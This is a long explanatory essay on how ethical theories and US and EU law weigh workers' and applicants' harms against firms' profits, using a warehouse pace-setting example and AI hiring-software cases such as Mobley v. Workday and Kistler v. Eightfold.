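In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never actually pay. The faster pace passes this test because the firm could pay $12 million in compensation and keep $3 million. The screening tool also passes. Ten people from group B lose jobs that ten people from group A now get, so if the jobs are worth the same to all of them, those gains and losses cancel out and only the insurer's $300,000 gain counts.

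One test for whether a change is justified is whether the winners could compensate the losers. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, since nobody is then worse off, and that if they don't, the losers have no obvious reason to care that they could have. Defenders usually reply that a government can tax the winners more cheaply than it can block each change, and that the same people won't lose every time, though warehouse pickers might.

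The test can also favour whichever pace the firm already uses. Suppose the workers would want $16 million to accept the faster pace, but could afford to pay only $10 million to avoid it. If the warehouse is slow today, the firm's $15 million gain is too small to compensate them, so under the test it should stay slow. If it is already fast, it should stay fast, because the workers can't pay the firm enough to make up for losing that gain.

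### Extra weight for the worse off

On the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made prominent, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This goes further than distributional weights based on income, because the same improvement in someone's life, not just an extra dollar, counts for more if that life is going badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes two of Parfit's examples. In one, Blue faces 100 days of pain and each of many other people faces ten. A doctor can spare either Blue or all the others, and most people would probably choose Blue even if the others' pain added up to more. In the other, everyone faces 100 days, and the doctor can spare Blue all of them or spare everyone, including Blue, ten days each. Here it seems better to help everyone. Parfit concluded that Blue's claim was strong in the first example because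 she would otherwise be so much worse off than the others, and that the number of people helped still matters when they are equally badly off.

Under the priority view, the harm in the pace case would nearly always outweigh the profit, unless the owners are also poor. The view's implications for the screening tool are less predictable, because it gives extra weight to worse-off individuals, not to groups. If the ten people from group B who lose out are richer than the ten from group A who replace them, the view favours the tool.

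Nobody can say how large the extra weight should be. If it is small, enough tiny savings for comfortable customers would still justify a worker's broken back, but if it is huge, almost no business could operate. Defenders of the extra weight can fairly reply that counting everyone's gains equally is also a choice of weight, and that the case about work pace needs only a rough answer.

### Profit from badly working markets

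The philosopher Joseph Heath justifies letting firms pursue profit on the grounds that competitive markets tend towards Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) describes his business ethics as the regulations, and the norms beyond them, that preserve this outcome. A firm should therefore pass up profits that exist only because a market works badly. *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of Heath's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists duties that include minimising costs to outsiders, reducing gaps in what the two sides of a deal know, and not opposing regulation that corrects market imperfections.

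Some of the warehouse's $15 million probably comes from such failures, since taxpayers may cover part of the injured pickers' medical bills and applicants may not know how fast they would have to work. In a market without these problems, where workers could also change jobs easily, the firm would have to pay roughly $12 million more in wages and cover the medical bills itself. If it paid those costs, it could speed up the work and keep whatever was left of the $15 million.

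Heath's approach gives the insurer much less reason to hold back, because the tool narrows a gap in information about who will make a good clerk. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue object that the approach does not rule out significant harms even under perfect competition. A person whose skills no employer wants could go hungry in a perfectly efficient economy. One reply is that governments can deal with this through taxes and benefits much better than managers can.

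Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects that real markets are too far from the ideal for the approach to apply. When many markets fail at once, correcting one failure may not make the economy more efficient. For example, if one warehouse pays the full cost of its injuries, orders may move to a cheaper rival with a worse safety record. Endörfer and Larue add that the approach is too demanding if firms must achieve efficiency and too lax if they can give up on it. Still, a manager can follow the rule "don't profit from what applicants don't know" without a theory of efficiency, and it rules out one of the worst features of pace-setting software.

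### What people could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is based on the idea that people should be able to justify their actions to everyone they affect. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. To be reasonable, the person rejecting a principle has to consider other people's reasons for wanting it. Objections must also be personal, so nobody can object on behalf of a group or a total.

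In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon compared only the strongest individual objection on each side. He imagined a technician in great pain at a television station. The staff can help the technician only by interrupting a match that millions are watching. No viewer's objection to missing part of a match is as strong as the technician's, so the number of viewers doesn't matter. Similarly, a picker who loses $80,000 has a stronger objection than any customer who would save a dollar or two.

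Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls this ban on adding up a mistake. A swimmer stranded alone on a rock can't reasonably object if a lifeboat instead saves five people on another rock, because he has to take account of all five. But reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The technician's pain releases the station from its promise to the viewers, so the viewers have no claims to add up. If the station needed only routine maintenance, the number of viewers would matter. By the same reasoning, a warehouse's promise of next-day delivery is a good reason to schedule repairs at night, but not to leave an injured picker on the floor.

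The pace case is harder because nobody knows in advance who will get hurt. Some people get hurt in every warehouse, so a principle against all risk would close them all. The contractualism entry compares two people who die in accidents. A careful driver kills Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life and so could have accepted the small risk in advance. Falling debris from a plane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life. He got nothing from air travel, so he could have objected to the risk before anyone knew whom the debris would hit.

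A picker at the faster pace has an extra 1.5% chance each year of losing $80,000, an average loss of $1,200 a year. With a $1,500 raise he is in roughly Bob's position, and with no raise he is closer to Jeb's. Contractualists can reply to Jeb that he benefits from a society in which people may pursue their own aims, even if this puts others at a small risk. A firm could make a similar argument about cheap deliveries, but it is less convincing when the same people face a 1.5% risk every year.

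In the screening case, the ten people who lose jobs and the ten who gain them have equally strong reasons, which cancel out. A rejected applicant can also object to how a principle treats her, regardless of what she loses. If the tool marked her down for her race, this objection would be strong, and a $300,000 gain for the owners would not outweigh it. If it measured her skill at reading insurance policies, her objection would be weaker.

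Scanlon concedes that he has no general account of when a reason is relevant, or of when many small burdens outweigh a few large ones, and he thinks relevance is broadly a moral question. A manager may therefore have to judge what is right before using his method to find out. Scanlon replies that deciding whether a reason is strong enough differs from deciding what is right, and that other theories also struggle to compare large and small harms. He is right about other theories, but that doesn't help a manager decide a close case.

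### Employers as governments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more concerned with who sets the pace. In her preface to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, she recalls arguing in her 2017 book *Private Government* that US law makes employers dictators of their workplaces, with power even over workers' off-duty lives. By "private" she means that the people taking orders have no say in them and usually no right to have their interests considered.

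Anderson accepts that large firms need managers who can give orders, since no contract can list everything a worker may have to do. She denies that this justifies giving workers no say. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, because either side can walk away. Anderson replies that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also compares employment with marriage under the old common law, which gave a husband control of his wife's property and wages. Letting wives divorce freely would not have made those terms fair, because agreeing to one option doesn't justify the range of options on offer.

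On this view, a firm can't settle the pace case just by paying its workers $12 million. The workers should also have some say over the pace, through a union or a system like Germany's, in which workers take part in running firms. Anderson's argument applies less directly to the screening case because applicants don't yet take orders from the insurer. It matters there mainly because people rejected by a tool that many employers use are less able to leave a bad employer later.

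Giving workers a say does not remove the harm either. Suppose 8,000 young pickers vote for a faster pace and a raise, and most of the extra injuries fall on 2,000 older ones. Anderson proposes combining a say for workers with basic rights that neither managers nor a majority can remove. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which injuries those rights should prevent, and Anderson's account of power doesn't cover that question.

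### Does taking the job settle it?

Friedman's defence relies on workers' agreement, which can justify very little. A picker who learns his target from a colleague's warning letter didn't agree to it when he took the job. Even someone who knew the target may have accepted it only because he had no other offer.

Scanlon thinks having had a good enough opportunity to avoid a harm matters much more than having signed something. In one of his examples, a city has to move hazardous waste and warns everyone to stay indoors. One resident, Curious, climbs the barrier to have a look and damages her lungs. She has no complaint, because the city gave her the chance to stay safe. A critic imagined the city moving the waste in secret, which would injure fewer people because no warning would attract the curious. Most people still think the city should give the warning, and contractualists explain this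 by saying that officials who hide a danger fail to treat residents as responsible adults.

A warehouse that hides its targets to avoid worrying people is open to the same objection, even if they would worry. But a warning helps a picker less than it helps the people in Scanlon's city, who can easily stay at home for a day. If his only alternative is unemployment, a warning doesn't give him a reasonable way to avoid the danger.

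Philosophers also disagree about whether a deal can be wrong when both sides knowingly agree to it and both gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, and most philosophers think a deal can be exploitative even if both sides gain.

The argument that it can't be wrong is simple:

1. The warehouse has no duty to hire anyone in particular.
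2. The job makes the picker better off than no job, and he accepts it freely.
3. A deal that is better for both sides, and that both accept, can't be morally worse than no deal.
4. So if the warehouse may refuse to hire him, it may also hire him on these terms.

The third step is known as the nonworseness claim. Alan Wertheimer discussed it in the 1990s and rejected it, and *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that a moral position can reject it and still be consistent and intuitive. One way to reject it is to say that some duties begin only when a person chooses to act. For example, nobody has to hire a babysitter, but anyone who does has to tell her that the dog bites. The drawback is that an employer may then turn a worker away but may not offer him a poor deal, even if he would prefer the deal to being turned away. Critics of exploitation can answer that a fair deal was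 also available, and that the law might sensibly allow some deals that are morally wrong.

By contrast, *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that many standard examples of exploitation involve morally valid consent and so are not wrong. This is most persuasive for a new worker who knows the pace and has other offers. It is much weaker for someone who had worked at a warehouse for ten years before it brought in the software. He agreed to the old pace, and he would lose his seniority by leaving.

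John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a fair price is the going market rate. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a port close to famine, since everyone there faced the same price. But if anchors usually sell for £100, he thought it unjust to charge a captain £5,000 because his ship is in distress. By this standard, a ride-hailing company may raise or lower pay for all drivers as demand changes. It acts unjustly if its software offers one driver £8 for a trip when others get £12, because it predicts that he is desperate enough to accept.

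### Judging people by accurate statistics

The screening tool also judges each applicant by how similar people have performed in the past. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans them by treating them as having less worth than others. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on history and social context, so accuracy does not excuse a demeaning one. An employer who rejects everyone whose surname begins with A is foolish but does not demean them. This fits her later argument with Creel that a single employer's arbitrary rule does not in itself wrong the people it rejects.

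Hellman has also argued that people have a reason not to compound an injustice. One of her examples is insurers that charged battered women more because they were more likely to die. The insurers' prediction was accurate, and they had not beaten anyone, but they made the violence a reason to treat its victims worse. If group B does worse on the insurer's hiring test because its schools got less money, the insurer does something similar when it uses the scores. Almost every skill reflects past advantages, so an absolute rule against compounding injustice would make hiring impossible. Hellman instead treats the duty as one reason among others, which a hospital's need for skilled surgeons could easily outweigh.

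Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the best-known defence of statistical judgement, argues that every judgement about an individual relies on generalisations. An interviewer who trusts a confident answer assumes that confident people tend to do well, usually on worse evidence than the software has for its score. Refusing to use accurate evidence also harms people, including the better-qualified applicants who then lose the job.

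That defence is better for some kinds of evidence than for others. Because any test is partly luck, the most accurate prediction combines a person's score with the average of her group:

prediction = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Suppose a hiring test has a reliability of 0.75, on a scale from 0 (pure luck) to 1 (no luck at all). Two applicants both score 70, but group A averages 60 and group B averages 50. The predicted score is three quarters the applicant's own score and one quarter the group average, so the applicant from A gets 67.5 and the one from B gets 65. The applicant from B ranks lower only because of how other people in her group did. Many people would call this unfair even though the prediction is accurate, and Schauer himself treated race as a special case, partly because people tend to give it too much weight.

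With a more reliable test, the firm has much less to gain from using the group average. If r is 0.95, the predictions are 69.5 and 69, a gap of half a point instead of 2.5. An employer that says it needs group data for accuracy should explain why it can't test applicants better, although longer tests also take more of applicants' time. Better testing does not answer Hellman's other objection. Group B would still score lower on average, and if an injustice caused this, the insurer would still be acting on the effects of that injustice.

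### Where the views part

| View | What it compares the harm with | Do harms and gains add up across people? | Is it enough that the firm could pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | No deal with the worker | No, each person decides whether to take part | Payment isn't required if the worker agreed |
| Kaldor and Hicks | The situation before the change | Yes, in dollars | Yes |
| Priority view | Anything else the firm could do | Yes, with more weight for the worse off | No |
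| Heath | A well-working competitive market | No, efficiency does not trade one person's loss for another's gain | No |
| Scanlon | Other principles people could live by | Only relevant reasons, and only against an objection | No |
| Anderson | A workplace where workers have a say | Adding up can't replace having a say | No |

Whether the faster pace is justified can depend on the baseline, even if the injuries stay the same. Suppose a firm opens a new warehouse that runs at the faster pace from the first day, and tells every applicant so. The workers are better off than if the warehouse hadn't opened, but they lose an average of $1,200 a year each compared with the same warehouse at the slower pace. Friedman would see nothing to justify, while on the priority view the firm still has to explain why it didn't choose the slower pace. For a warehouse that speeds up later, "no warehouse" is a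 poor baseline because the workers already had the slower job.

Whether harms add up matters most when the gains are small and widely spread. If the warehouse shipped insulin, and the faster pace spared 200 patients an injury as bad as those of the 150 pickers, Scanlon's revised theory would probably allow that pace, because each picker's objection would be matched by a patient's equally strong reason in favor. The theory would not allow the faster pace to get headphones to customers a day sooner, however many customers benefited. Kaldor and Hicks would allow it in both cases if the total gains were large enough.

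The disagreement about unpaid compensation seems the easiest to resolve, since the firm could pay. The $13 million payment considered earlier, a $1,300 raise for every worker, should satisfy Heath and go a long way towards satisfying Scanlon, but a worker who got hurt would still be $78,700 worse off. The firm can't pay only the workers injured by the faster pace, because 550 workers now get hurt each year and nobody can tell which 400 would have been hurt anyway. Paying all 550 in full would cost $44 million, nearly three times the gain. Dividing the $12 million cost of the 150 extra injuries among them would give each about $21,800, roughly a quarter of what the injury cost.

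## How do courts and regulators weigh harm against profit?

Under US discrimination law, a disparate impact claim goes through three steps, and the employer's costs and profits count differently at each one. Judges have to decide even close cases, which is easier because they never have to add up what applicants lose and compare the total with what the employer gains.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

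The applicant must first show that a particular practice had a significant adverse impact, and profit has no bearing on this step. In the screening case, the insurer's tool has an impact ratio of 0.67, and one year's hires are just enough to make the gap statistically significant. A balanced result at a later stage would not protect the insurer. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that fair overall promotion rates did not excuse a test that screened out Black candidates at an earlier stage, so applicants can challenge the software's screening on its own.

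The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This idea comes from Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs, although employees without them were already doing those jobs well. Profit helps the employer's case only indirectly. A tool that picks better insurance claims clerks can pass because it measures whether people can do the work. A filter that screens out applicants with six-month employment gaps, and only saves recruiters' time, probably can't, since a gap is weak evidence of how well someone handles claims.

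Courts disagree about how closely a hiring test must relate to the job. Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. In Lanning v. SEPTA (1999), an appeals court held that such a cutoff must measure the minimum a person needs to do the job, and that showing faster runners make better officers was not enough to justify it. The transit agency later won by showing that people who failed the run did much worse at police tasks. Under this standard, an employer using the pymetrics games would have to defend the pass mark of 0.5 as well as the games.

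If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an available, less discriminatory alternative. This is the first step at which cost counts openly. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that an alternative's cost and other burdens help determine whether it would work equally well. No statute or ruling limits how much extra cost an employer must accept. Suppose another tool would hire 50 clerks from each group, but 74 of the 100 would do well instead of 75, and the insurer would lose $20,000 a year. A court could reasonably rule for either side.

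The size of the harm barely matters at this point. The insurer must adopt the alternative if it is equally good and costs the same, even to save a few jobs for group B. But if only 60 of the alternative's hires would do well, the insurer can keep its tool, however badly group B needs the work. The law therefore requires firms to make nearly free improvements, but not to give up a large profit to prevent an even larger harm.

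The rules are stricter for disparate treatment, where cost is no defence. In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), a public utility made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled against the utility even though the statistics were accurate and the cost was real.

Employers face looser rules for older applicants. Under the federal age discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court held in 2005 that the employer need not choose the least harmful method. Disability law refers to cost directly, allowing an employer to refuse an accommodation that would cause "significant difficulty or expense". An applicant with a speech impairment could therefore have a better chance of getting a large firm to replace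 a recorded interview than a 60-year-old would have of challenging the same firm's ranking software.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on hiring software is still at an early stage. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he says one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

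A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they sound. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers. If every application had that average 7.6% chance, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But if people had only a 1% chance each time because the jobs were popular or a poor match, more than a third of them would be rejected all 100 times, even without discrimination.

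In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that a software vendor is not an employer and so can't be liable under these laws. She reasoned that the statutes also cover "any agent" of an employer, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject applicants. She gave the example of a vendor that secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be.

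The judge did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, since it does not find workers for employers, and she dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. For this ruling she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is low and that the main effect of certification is to let lawyers notify people who might want to join. Workday had warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that a company accused of widespread discrimination can't avoid having people notified just because there are so many of them.

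| Date | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A vendor can be liable as an employer's agent | Whether Workday's software actually made or shaped the decisions |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can join one age claim, for now | Whether the software put them at a disadvantage |
| March 2026 | Applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age law | Whether higher courts will agree |
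| May 2026 | Workday can keep the results of its bias tests secret | What the tests found |
| June 2026 | California's discrimination law can apply, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from there | Whether Workday broke it |
| July 2026 | Workday can't appeal the ruling on age claims yet | The appeal itself |

The March ruling is the most vulnerable to reversal. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the age law does not protect applicants from neutral-looking rules (HR Dive, 2026). Lin followed an earlier California decision and gave weight to the EEOC's long-standing view. If a higher court reverses her, the age claim could fail no matter how the software treated older people.

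The June ruling could affect the most people. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at a firm that defends employers, explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026) that a company running hiring tools from California may be liable under state law even to applicants who live elsewhere. The court also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor, argue that the software penalises signs of illness such as medical leave, but it did not decide whether the software does so. Her claim resembles the complaint about the six-month filter.

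The May ruling on evidence may prove the most important. Attorney-client privilege protects the results of Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The plaintiffs need that data to compare selection rates, the first step of their claim, and some of the customers had told them to get it from Workday. The court did order Workday to produce official records about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools.

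Companies have a perverse incentive to route their testing through lawyers, which can keep bad results from the people they reject. The same secrecy keeps good results from regulators and applicants. A firm that wanted to prove in court that it had searched properly for a fairer model would probably have to give up that secrecy.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent classes of applicants, and Workday asked in November to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that it has seen no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the expert's data did not include it. Workday also says that applicants report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that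 switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

That last argument is reasonable but limited. Most job applications fail at any employer, so the comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants, which similar reports of silence don't provide. The missing age data is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who must prove their case, but it doesn't show that the software is fair. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

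### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to see a score

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose software ranks applicants for large employers. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which does not require them to prove discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) says the company allegedly gathers data from online sources, including social media, and names Microsoft and Chevron among its customers. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before a human reads their applications.

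The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's match score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a law Congress wrote for credit bureaus and background checks. If they are right, employers would have to tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could then correct mistakes. For example, a claims clerk whose score assumed she had been idle for eight months could explain that she had been caring for her father.

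In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it sells software that employers use internally and so is not a reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). This argument is weaker if, as the plaintiffs allege, the software adds information from elsewhere to what applicants submit.

The law allows penalties of $100 to $1,000 per person for a wilful violation, so a case covering a million applicants could lead to penalties of $100 million to $1 billion, although federal courts require each person to have suffered a real injury. The employer's profit plays almost no part in such a case, because the law gives people a right to see and dispute the report even if secrecy would save the employer money.

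### The federal retreat and the states

The US government has turned against disparate impact claims. The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on this basis. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued an opinion against the EEOC's rules. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges, so private cases such as Mobley can continue.

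EEOC enforcement matters most to people who can't find a lawyer. The agency can demand an employer's selection data during an investigation, while an applicant usually sees only a rejection email. Without the agency, the firms that would be liable for adverse impact are also the ones best placed to detect it.

Several states and the EU have moved the other way, though many of their rules are new, narrow or delayed. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 947, would bar employers from firing or disciplining workers using AI alone. On October 1, a day after the signing deadline, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed the bill as awaiting the governor's signature. Governor Newsom vetoed a similar bill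 in 2025, so SB 947 may not have become law.

| Rule | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights rules on automated decisions | Apply discrimination law to hiring software, require firms to keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | Bans AI with a discriminatory effect in employment, requires notice to workers | In force since January 2026 |
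| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers can't blame the AI | In force since October 2026 |
| Colorado AI law | Original version required "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination | Postponed to June 2026, then apparently replaced by a narrower law that relies on notices and review, due in January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Annual bias audit, published results, notice to applicants | In force, weakly enforced |
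| Warehouse quota laws in California, New York and other states | Written quotas, no quota that prevents breaks or toilet visits | In force |
| EU AI Act, employment rules | Risk controls, human oversight, notice to workers | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Explanations and human review of automated decisions, limits on data | Deadline for national laws was December 2, 2026 |

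The EU has postponed only part of the AI Act. The Act's ban on software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide whether to close a worker's account, but it covers platforms such as Uber, not ordinary warehouses. Its implementation deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to know whether it has changed how platforms treat workers.

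In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. A firm that operates nationally may therefore have to follow a state rule that the federal government is trying to overturn.

### When breaking the rule is cheaper

A firm that looks only at money will follow a rule when:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

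Safety fines in the United States often fail this test. The Senate HELP Committee's investigation of Amazon found that the maximum fine for a serious violation was about $16,000. Federal inspectors had proposed fines totaling less than $300,000 for more than 50 violations at the company, an average of under $6,000 each. Amazon made roughly $300,000 in profit every three minutes in 2024.

In the pace example, faster work earns a firm $15 million a year, and inspectors would have to find and prove more than 900 serious violations a year to cancel that gain. Even a small warehouse may find it cheaper to risk a fine. In the earlier example, slowing down would cost a warehouse $9,000 a year more than it saved on insurance. If an inspector came every 20 years on average, the fine would have to exceed $180,000 to make slowing down worthwhile. Even the fines for repeated or wilful violations, which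 are about ten times as high as those for serious ones, would not be enough.

Inspectors also struggle to prove that a fast pace is illegal. Congress repealed the federal ergonomics rule in 2001, so inspectors must rely on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards and make the case site by site. In December 2024 Amazon settled several such cases for $145,000 and agreed to ergonomic measures across its US warehouses. Those measures could help workers far more than the fine.

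Discrimination cases have a similar weakness. Workers who win a disparate impact case under Title VII can recover lost wages, but not damages for distress or punitive damages. Suppose ten members of group B lose a clerk's job at the insurer each year, and each loses about $8,300 in pay before catching up elsewhere. The insurer would owe $83,000 a year plus legal fees, while its tool earns $300,000. Even if the insurer were certain to lose, the payment alone would not deter it, but a court order to stop using the tool would.

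Enforcement can still be useful, because firms don't respond only to the fine. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied Californian workplaces chosen at random for state safety inspections. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their costs by 26% compared with similar workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Inspections seem to draw managers' attention to hazards that they can fix cheaply. This is good evidence for ordinary hazards such as unguarded machines, but a firm that profits from a fast pace in its warehouses may be much less willing to change it.

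Publicity can also deter violations. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson measured this effect using the federal safety agency's practice of issuing press releases only for fines above a certain amount. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry, about the same effect as 210 inspections. Amazon already gets a lot of bad publicity, so one more press release would probably affect it less than it would a local builder.

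### Who does the weighing

Each way of regulating gives somebody different the job of comparing the harm with the profit.

| Approach | Who weighs harm against profit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Legislators, in advance and for every firm | EU ban on inferring workers' emotions |
| Audit | The employer, after seeing the results | New York City's audit law |
| Disclosure | Workers and applicants, by complaining or leaving | Warehouse quota laws, the claim against Eightfold |
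| Liability | Judges and juries, after the harm | Mobley v. Workday |
| Bargaining | Managers and workers, firm by firm | Union contracts, German works councils |

**Bans** suit harms that no profit could justify, and they are simple to enforce because nobody has to measure the harm or the profit. But they can backfire if employers still have a reason to use the information a ban hides. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Before the laws, white applicants to companies that asked the question received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants. Afterwards, they received 43% more, probably because employers used race to guess who had a record. A ban on filters for employment gaps could similarly lead firms to guess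 who had taken time off to care for children.

Audits can reveal a problem, but in New York City the employer mostly decides whether to comply. The city's audit law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and a firm can conclude for itself that its recruiters still make the decisions. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many used no software it covered.

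A state audit in December 2025 found that the city was failing to enforce the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Fines are up to $1,500 per violation per day, or more than $500,000 a year for a single continuing violation, so weak penalties are not the main problem. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. A vendor's pooled figures can hide adverse impact in particular jobs.

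**Disclosure** costs firms little and could help applicants bargain for higher pay before they accept a hard job. California's quota law, in force since 2022, requires warehouses to give workers their quotas in writing. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for about 59,000 violations at two warehouses, or $100 each. Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas. The fine is about 20 times what federal inspectors proposed for more than 50 safety violations, mainly because the state counted each worker and pay period separately. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of these laws on injuries. They would least help workers who already know their quotas and have no other job offers.

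**Liability** makes firms pay for harm that legislators did not foresee, and the threat of a lawsuit may change what they do long before any judgment. It works slowly, as Mobley shows, and mostly helps people who can prove their case. The legal scholar Michael Selmi found in 2006 that plaintiffs won only about a quarter of disparate impact claims in trial courts and a fifth on appeal. Weak claims may explain part of that, and such counts leave out settlements. Still, an employer with legal advice has good reason to think it would probably win. Liability also discourages firms from testing for bias, because the results can be used against them in court. If courts protect the results, applicants lose that evidence.

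**Bargaining** uses knowledge that judges and legislators lack, such as which work targets harm workers and which are only annoying. Alison Morantz (2013) compared US coal mines from 1993 to 2010 and linked unions to 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and an even larger fall in deaths. Unionised mines may differ in ways the study could not measure, and findings about hazards such as cave-ins may not apply to injuries such as sore shoulders.

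Bargaining can also cost owners a lot. David Lee and Alexandre Mas (2012) found that union election wins reduced companies' market value by about 10% on average, or roughly $40,000 per union worker. Part of that loss is probably money moved from shareholders to workers, which is the purpose of bargaining, and part may come from investment that the firm no longer makes. Applicants gain little from bargaining, because a union negotiates for people who already have the job.
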